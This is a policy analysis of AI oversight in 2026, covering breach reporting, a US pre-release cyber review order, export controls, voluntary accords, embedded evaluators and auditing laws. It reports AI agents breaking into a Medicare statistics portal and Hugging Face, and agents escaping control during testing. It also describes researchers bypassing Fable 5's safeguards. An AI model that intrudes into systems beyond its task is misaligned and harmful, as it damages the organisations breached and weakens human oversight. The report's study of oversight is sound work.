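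OpenAI's delay in notifying Australia is the clearest example of one that a reporting rule could have shortened. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and messages released in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The company did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

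Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he apologised and said the company had learned to inform people even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

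The government lost time as well. OpenAI had emailed an address for public reports of security flaws, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia saw the message. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, about 92 days after the break-in.

A bill in the US Senate would require big Pentagon AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours. If OpenAI had owed Australia a similar duty from 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did but still 57 days after the break-in. Evidence can also be lost during long delays, because companies typically keep security logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar. The Medicare notice arrived about a week before that limit, and Google's confirmation came after it.

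Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome this. The company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It says it is spending over $500,000 a day on a search for more incidents, using its models to review about 50 petabytes of data.

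## What did the US order of June 2026 set up?

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary review, before release, of AI models with advanced cyber capabilities and gave the NSA the leading role. American officials were still writing the review procedure when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July.

### What the order provides

The full text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its third section sets out the review:

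- Federal agencies develop a classified benchmarking process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
- If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, disloyal insiders and intellectual property.
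- The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA share responsibility for the benchmark, but the NSA's director makes the final decision. The order is loosely worded about what that decision covers. It has the director make "such a determination", which refers back to a sentence about where to set the threshold, not about whether a particular model has crossed it. Commentators generally assume that the director decides both, and they are probably right, since the order names nobody else to designate a model.

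Under the order, officials can have a model for "up to" 30 days before the developer plans to give it to "other trusted partners", so the review could be much shorter than 30 days. The order doesn't specify how long those partners have the model before the public does, so officials could also have it for well over a month before its launch. Many reports wrongly counted the 30 days back from the model's release, including Breaking Defense (2026), which described them as "prior to publication", and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

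A separate section directed the Treasury to work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Its staff would confirm reported flaws, decide which to fix first, distribute the patches and coordinate scanning so that organisations don't interfere with each other. AI models can find flaws faster than people can repair them, so someone has to set priorities. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

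The review section's last clause provides that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that Trump could not lawfully have created such a system anyway without authority from an existing or new statute. The clause governs only how officials may read that section. They keep their powers under other laws, and they used one of those powers ten days later.

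### From 90 days to 30

The order responded to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes months of reported argument inside the administration between those who feared AI-assisted cyberattacks and those who feared that safety reviews would stifle innovation.

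An earlier draft gave the government 90 days with each model. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not want to impede the country's lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. The version he signed twelve days later gave the government 30 days.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the cut a "game changer" because companies could do the review alongside their other preparations for release. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), he also said that the 30 days were calendar days and that the framework was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for minor new versions. The order does not contain that limit, so whether minor versions are covered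 depends on the classified threshold.

### One model, day by day

Suppose a developer gives the government a new model on day 0 and plans to release it to trusted partners on day 30 and to the public on day 44.

| Day | Step | What the public knows about the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | The developer asks whether the model is covered | Whom to ask, and how, is unknown |
| Before 0 | Officials run the benchmark and the NSA director decides | The benchmark and threshold are classified; the order sets no deadline |
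| 0 | Officials get access | The security terms are unpublished, though journalists have reported some |
| 1–29 | Officials test the model | The tests and the testers are unknown |
| By 30 | The developer and officials choose partners | The order contains no criteria |
| 30 | Partners get the model | The 30-day limit is public; how long partners have the model before launch is unknown |
| 44 | The developer launches the model | The order requires no permission; what happens if officials object is unknown |

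Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August cites people briefed on the unpublished framework, who said it defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It explains neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". During the government's 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review.

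A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from 9 September, reports that companies still did not know how to approach the government or who would examine their models. One source said the definition of a covered model more or less relied on developers to recognize when they were making one.

The decision before day 0 could lengthen the process. If officials took three weeks to run the benchmark and classify the model, the developer would have to start on day −21, and 51 days would pass before any partner got access. The developer could ask earlier, since the order allows questions about models still under development. But an unfinished model might score below the threshold and the finished one above it.

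Officials reportedly asked companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible. The officials' findings would then apply more directly to the released product, but the developer would have less time to fix any problems.

### What followed

The White House said it had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials showed the final text to invited companies but did not let them scan or photograph it. Those companies were later working largely from memory to comply with a detailed agreement on security and confidentiality.

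That final text reportedly had no process for telling the public about incidents that models cause before release, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which had become public less than three weeks earlier.

The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers. On 3 December, the administration's AI task force met six companies that had signed a separate White House accord on self-policing. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they agreed for internal controls and auditors but does not mention the framework. By then the government had apparently neither published the framework nor named any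 covered model. The order does not require an announcement, so officials may have designated one privately.

The exclusion of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is well supported but not official. The order does not exempt them, but the framework does, according to Axios' sources, who added that the text says it does not restrict open models after release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) likewise reports that companies can submit closed models. Nobody outside the process can check the wording, and it may change. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering extending the framework to open models.

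The exclusion makes little difference for Chinese models, because their developers have no reason to volunteer for an American security review. It is harder to defend for American models, because a company can switch off a closed model that proves dangerous but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Officials can test an open model after release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but by then they can't prevent its spread.

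### Why Claude Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. The company gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model.

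Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. The government therefore caused the suspension, although its letter did not explicitly order a complete shutdown. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew Anthropic had no other way to comply. It also relays an official's statement that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

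The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could reproduce the demonstration. If so, attackers could have got the same results without bypassing Fable 5's safeguards.

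That account comes from Anthropic, whose product was suspended, and the public has little from the government to compare it with. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Confirmation from CAISI would be useful.

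On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to an approved group of American organisations. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) could not establish what Anthropic had changed about access by foreign nationals, which was the stated subject of the order. This makes it more likely that officials' real concern was the safeguards.

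Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, provide computing power for testing, and take part in the clearinghouse. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Its proposal scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it requires of an attacker, and how easy it is to find. Until developers and officials agree on a scale like this, a government has no settled way to decide which jailbreaks justify a recall.

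The US government and UK AISI had both helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but this did not protect the company. The review under Executive Order 14409 might not have helped either, because its benchmark measures what a model can do rather than how well its safeguards work.

### How voluntary is the review?

The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, not Executive Order 14409, sending the company a letter that told it it needed a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law allows this. A customer who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer, not the weights or the code, and under the department's own earlier guidance, merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The department could reply that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, a danger Anthropic has often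 warned about. At least one lawsuit, filed on 23 June, challenged the controls.

OpenAI's case was milder. It had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad release on about 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The article, also by Conner, argues that officials now decide when companies may release their best models, whatever the order says.

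Both cases date from June, before the framework existed, so they don't show that a company will suffer for declining the formal review. In response to informal requests, Anthropic reportedly refused to pause and lost access to its own product for 18 days, while OpenAI agreed to a limited launch and waited about 12. Still, a developer whose model alarms officials would be unwise to treat the next request as optional, even though the order gives it the right to refuse.

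### Who checks the NSA?

In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the order has the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered model and decide whether a model meets it. If the benchmark is faulty, nobody outside the process has the access and expertise to notice. A benchmark that is too easy would cover ordinary models, and one that measures the wrong skills could miss a dangerous model.

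Other agencies help write the benchmark, and the director has to consult several officials. This gives some protection, but these agencies and officials work for the same administration and may share its assumptions. Developers could object to a result, but they can't challenge the questions because they aren't allowed to see them.

The federation also complains that there are no published criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to a strong cyber model lets a bank find and repair its weaknesses before criminals have a similar tool, while a competing bank has to wait. Conner imagines an administration giving a new model to only one political party before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but a company left off the list has no published standard to appeal to.

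The federation proposes two changes:

- The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), privately run bodies that work under long contracts for the government, as outside assessors. They would examine models against the standard, and cleared federal officials would still make the final decision.
- NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

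The federation's candidates for the first job include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and staff who know the subject, and limits on their outside work mean they don't depend on money from the developers. The federation admits that another assessor would add time and cost.

The proposal addresses developers' influence better than the government's. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already pays them. The assessors could still catch technical mistakes, which are the federation's main concern, but they might hesitate to tell an important client that its threshold is wrong. Public criteria for partners would be cheaper and would not slow any test.

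### The case for secrecy and speed

Defenders of secrecy cite national security and the need to revise the framework as technology changes. National security is a strong reason to keep the benchmark secret, because publication would spoil the questions and a realistic hacking test might reveal weaknesses that only the government knows about.

It is less convincing for the threshold. A developer that knew the threshold could tune its model to fall just below it, but without knowing it, a developer can't tell whether to ask for a review. The order already allows officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and doing so consistently would solve most of this problem.

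Security is a poor reason to hide the procedure. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works. An attacker would gain little from knowing which office to contact or how long a decision takes. The names of trusted partners are more sensitive, because thieves might target those partners, but officials could publish the selection criteria without the names.

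Constant change is an even weaker argument for secrecy, since governments often revise public rules, as GSA did with its AI contract clause. Secrecy also favours the companies already involved, as *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues. Smaller developers may not need the rules yet, but they can't prepare for them without seeing them.

The argument for a short review is stronger, since 30 days is long compared with the four days UK AISI had to test GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The Congressional Research Service still warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks.

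GPT-6 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy network took 42.6 hours, which gives some idea of how much the shorter period limits testing. With a single copy of the network, officials could fit in 16 such runs in 30 days and 50 in 90 days. If the model failed every time, its true success rate could still be as high as 19% after 16 runs or 7% after 50, using the same 95% interval as before. Five copies running for 30 days would allow 80 runs and bring that upper limit below 5%. For tests like this, more computers and more people to check the results would help more than another 60 days.

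Extra time also can't guarantee that testers find the important flaws. Anthropic and its outside testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the government acted on Amazon's bypass three days after launch. The order's review ends before release, so officials also need a way to handle flaws discovered later.

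## When does voluntary cooperation need law behind it?

The review under Executive Order 14409 works only if companies keep their word. They have been making safety promises to governments since 2023, and researchers have checked whether they kept two sets of those promises.

### What companies did with earlier promises

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores each company against a rubric, with results from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. The six highest scores, all at least 60%, went to the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body made up of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

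The scores rest on public information, so a company may have scored low because it disclosed little, rather than because it did little. The commitments were often so vague that it was unclear what would count as keeping them. The White House also did not set up any way to monitor the companies or report their progress to the public. More than two years later, the study still found it highly uncertain what the companies had done.

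After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable.

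OpenAI's 83% and Anthropic's 34% measure different things. The White House study scored what companies had disclosed about their actions, while Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had committed to on paper. A company could behave better or worse than its framework requires. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. More seriously, they found that an outsider often couldn't tell whether a company had broken its promise. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and some had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

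In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. It listed the British and American institutes among the organisations it had worked with. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and they have no common technical standards. A willing developer may therefore struggle to find a suitable tester.

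Gaps in coverage are easier to see than delays in giving government testers access, because the agreements' handover dates are not public. Meta, for example, was not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May 2026. The Congressional Research Service complained that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

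### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. It also makes sure they don't break into other systems.
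- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

This is more specific than many of the promises Stelling and colleagues examined. Seven of the twelve frameworks in their study scored zero on internal audit. But the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no test method, according to Business Standard, so each company can decide what its own audit will involve. The 2023 commitments were similar in this respect. A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty, although Trump called it "morally binding". According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

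On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, the most visible result so far apart from the deadlines that the signatories agreed on 3 December. OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI had already made a stronger promise in September.

### Evaluators inside the companies

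On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched the pledge and spoke of "employee-like access". An evaluator who works inside a company for months can follow a model through training and ask staff to explain their decisions, which is impossible in a four-day test before release.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October, 33 days after the pledge, that six people from METR had company computers, office space and internal tools on a par with those of its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI's most detailed published terms are those for Apollo Research. The table combines accounts from Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and the blogger thezvi's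 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Material | Internal tools, but no customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | Selected models, training checkpoints, data and monitoring records, but no internal chat |
| Talking to staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | OpenAI approves staff in advance and must be told before a substantive talk with anyone else |
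| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories | OpenAI can request redactions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing anything it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but it lets the company keep an awkward fact out of a report if staff are the only source.

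The other three agreements are narrower. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has about six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which thezvi compares to contract work. He points out that none of the four agreements includes a check on whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

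Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, though the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Altman pledged employee-like access, and on the published terms OpenAI has not yet provided it, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would find it hard to do the job.

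Staff may also be afraid to help. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC article reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, reports that two of the three believe they were actually fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, other employees now have reason to hesitate before telling an assessor something unwelcome.

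Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison omits the most important difference, which is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement. According to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, both companies at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and Anthropic became more open during the talks.

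### Do invited evaluators speak freely?

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed the argument with the help of non-public material, and its published *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. No law had required Anthropic to submit the report for review.

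A second METR study, published on 5 November, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR drew its own conclusions from internal data and staff interviews, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the study harder for others to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

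His second reason is a good one, since publishing a recipe for faster development could increase the danger METR was measuring. But thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk. Readers have to trust METR without seeing why it reached its conclusion. A government body with the right to read the full version could check the redactions without making the material public.

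An evaluator's independence is also open to doubt when it is paid by the company it assesses. Anthropic pays Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is also to act as an evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would fund their own work. This would remove the conflict of interest but limit the work to what donors will support.

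### What the laws require

The legal designs differ most in what happens when a company says no.

| Design | Who tests | Who pays | What is published | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The company and outside evaluators; the EU's AI Office can also test | The company for its own tests, the EU for official ones | Summaries where needed; the AI Office gets fuller reports | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
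| California's SB 53 | The company, with outsiders if it chooses | The company | Its safety framework and reports on new models | No duty to admit testers; up to $1 million for each violation of the law |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Registered private auditors, if the company wants an audit | Normally the company | A register of auditors | Nothing, because these laws don't require an audit |

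The EU's AI Act is the only one of these backed by an official tester. Companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks must evaluate those models and reduce the risks. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, under which they give the AI Office their safety frameworks. The code also calls for qualified outside evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched for an evaluator without success.

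Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can demand access to the model and its source code. It can do this to investigate a systemic risk, or when the company's information is not enough to judge compliance. This is a reserve power rather than a routine test before every release. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

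SB 53, which California's governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, works mainly through disclosure. Large developers have to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers who report serious risks. They also have to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but they can lawfully answer that none did. The law makes a company's own framework enforceable, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as violating one, and vaguer frameworks make violations harder to prove.

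New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar model. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

SB 813 and AB 1405, both signed on 9 September 2026, regulate the auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organisations", private bodies that have shown the expertise and independence to assess AI systems. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register for anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law. From 2029, auditors may not review their own earlier work or take a job where a business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company within the past 12 months. If Accenture's joint business with Anthropic carried out such an audit, that would at least raise a question under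 these rules.

OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would have its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

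Proposals in Congress differ on who should test AI models. The Congressional Research Service cites one bill that would make evaluation compulsory, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act. Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 framework proposes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). An earlier bill that she sponsored with senators from both parties would give CAISI a statutory basis, but for developing voluntary standards, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* explains. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would rely on private verifiers instead.

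### Suing over a broken promise

General law can also apply to a voluntary commitment. California is suing OpenAI, claiming that the company misled the public about how safely it develops and tests models, and that its testing is a public nuisance. The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI says that the state has singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

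The penalties alone might hardly matter. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, though it could count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would cost far more.

A lawsuit like this comes after the damage, and it may discourage companies from making specific safety promises. If a specific promise can become evidence of deception, a cautious lawyer will recommend a vague one. A law that specifies what every company must promise avoids this problem.

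### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI companies, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed a compromise in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators that can achieve it. Companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would check their results.

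The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) applies a version of this idea. It would make adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk the single public standard and license competing organisations to verify that companies meet it. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work failed in practice, according to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this model and sponsored SB 813. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that requirements would vary with developer size and that uniform national rules would prevent a patchwork of state ones. OpenAI has backed the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

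The advantage of leaving test methods to verifiers is that Congress would not have to write one into a statute. UK AISI's basic cyber tasks became too easy within months, and a method fixed by law would probably have lasted no longer. The main danger is that verifiers will compete by being lenient.

As an invented example, suppose a model has a serious fault, and fixing it would delay the release at a cost of $10 million. A strict verifier finds the fault 80% of the time and a lenient one 40%, so the expected cost of delay is $8 million with the strict verifier and $4 million with the lenient one. A developer who cares only about delay would pay up to $4 million more for the lenient verifier.

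The threat of losing a licence discourages this. Let *L* be the licence's value to the verifier and *q* the chance that a missed fault is later discovered and the verifier loses its licence. The lenient verifier misses the fault 60% of the time and the strict one 20%, so leniency adds 0.4 × *q* × *L* to the expected loss. That exceeds $4 million only if *q* × *L* is more than $10 million. If the licence is worth $50 million, officials would have to discover more than one missed fault in five and revoke the licence each time.

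Waiting for accidents is unlikely to catch that many, because most faults never cause a visible disaster. Officials could instead retest some of the models that verifiers passed. If they retested a third of them and found 80% of the missed faults in that third, *q* would be about 27%, enough to make leniency unprofitable in this example. So a system of private verifiers still needs a competent government laboratory, though a smaller one than if officials tested everything.

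Brundage and colleagues propose other protections against developers shopping for a lenient auditor. They recommend standard terms of engagement, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the firms that audit listed American companies. These measures would help little if only two or three organisations could do the work, because officials would hesitate to close one.

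### Safe harbours

A verifier's approval is worth more to a developer if it also gives legal protection. An early draft of SB 813 would have let certification create a legal presumption in the developer's favour in civil suits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. That protection seems to have been removed before the bill became law. The summary of the law from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, doesn't mention it. Mondaq reports only that, according to one of the two laws, an audit "can help mitigate" liability, which is much weaker than a presumption.

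Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing an accident with claims of $500 million, and that without a safe harbour the victims would win 60% of the time. The developer's expected cost is 2% × 60% × $500 million, or $6 million. A presumption in the developer's favour cuts the victims' chance of winning to 30%, and full immunity cuts it to zero. The developer could spend $2 million on a repair that would halve the chance of an accident.

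| Protection for a certified model | Expected cost of claims | What certification saves | What the repair saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6 million | $0 | $3 million |
| Presumption of reasonable care | $3 million | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| Full immunity | $0 | $6 million | $0 |

Without protection, the developer makes the repair but gains nothing in court from certification. Either kind of protection gives it good reason to seek certification, but once certified, it has no financial reason to make the repair. Immunity also removes much of the developer's reason to want a strict verifier, because it would not pay for an accident that a lenient one failed to prevent.

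A legislature can avoid the worst of this by letting a developer keep its safe harbour only if it fixes the serious faults the verifier found and promptly reports new ones. The developer would still have little reason to look for faults the verifier missed, so protection for honest mistakes seems safer than immunity from all claims.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a different kind of safe harbour, which would protect good-faith safety researchers and auditors who follow established practice, while ensuring that victims still have someone to sue. This is easier to defend, because an auditor who fears a lawsuit may avoid the most informative tests, and protecting auditors need not reduce what a developer owes its victims.

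### Where a legal duty would help most

The best argument for law is that it applies to companies that would rather not take part. The accord places no obligation, even a moral one, on anyone other than its six signatories. The Congressional Research Service warns that the order's review will have gaps if major developers decline it, and the developer with the most to hide may be the one that most needs testing. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company can also decide which questions an evaluator may ask, as OpenAI's agreements show.

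Statutes usually last longer than executive orders or corporate policies. President Biden's order on safe AI lasted less than 15 months before President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office. Companies can change policy even faster, since a new chief executive can rewrite a safety framework without legislative approval. State laws are vulnerable, however, because the FRONTIER Act is meant to replace them with uniform national standards.

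Voluntary schemes are faster. METR was working inside Anthropic about a month after the pledge, while AB 1405's original deadline for registering auditors was more than two years after its signing. Companies can also fix a bad arrangement without waiting for a legislature, as Anthropic did when it loosened its terms on publication.

METR's critical reviews show that voluntary access can produce franker disclosure, but the claim that it does has less support. A company under legal compulsion might hand over only what the law specifies and have its lawyers review every answer. But voluntary access at OpenAI came with approved lists of staff and conditions on using what they said. Employees there might speak more freely if the law protected them. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report serious risks, but an everyday conversation with a private evaluator may not count as such a report.

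These arguments support a fairly narrow law. Legislators could require frontier developers to admit qualified evaluators, forbid retaliation against staff who talk to them, and guarantee evaluators the right to publish, with an official to settle disputes over redactions. Companies have resisted these terms most, and the terms don't go out of date when a new model appears. Evaluators and developers could still choose the tests and change them as often as needed for new models.

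## What have joint research programmes produced?

In joint research, public and private partners contribute staff, data, money or models to develop methods or tools that they hope will also work on later models. A government test examines one company's model, and its findings start to go out of date when the next model appears. How useful joint research is to others depends on how much the partners share.

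| Programme | Governments contribute | Companies contribute | Main result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear classifier | Weapons experts and a list of warning signs | A model and engineers | A filter on part of one company's traffic |
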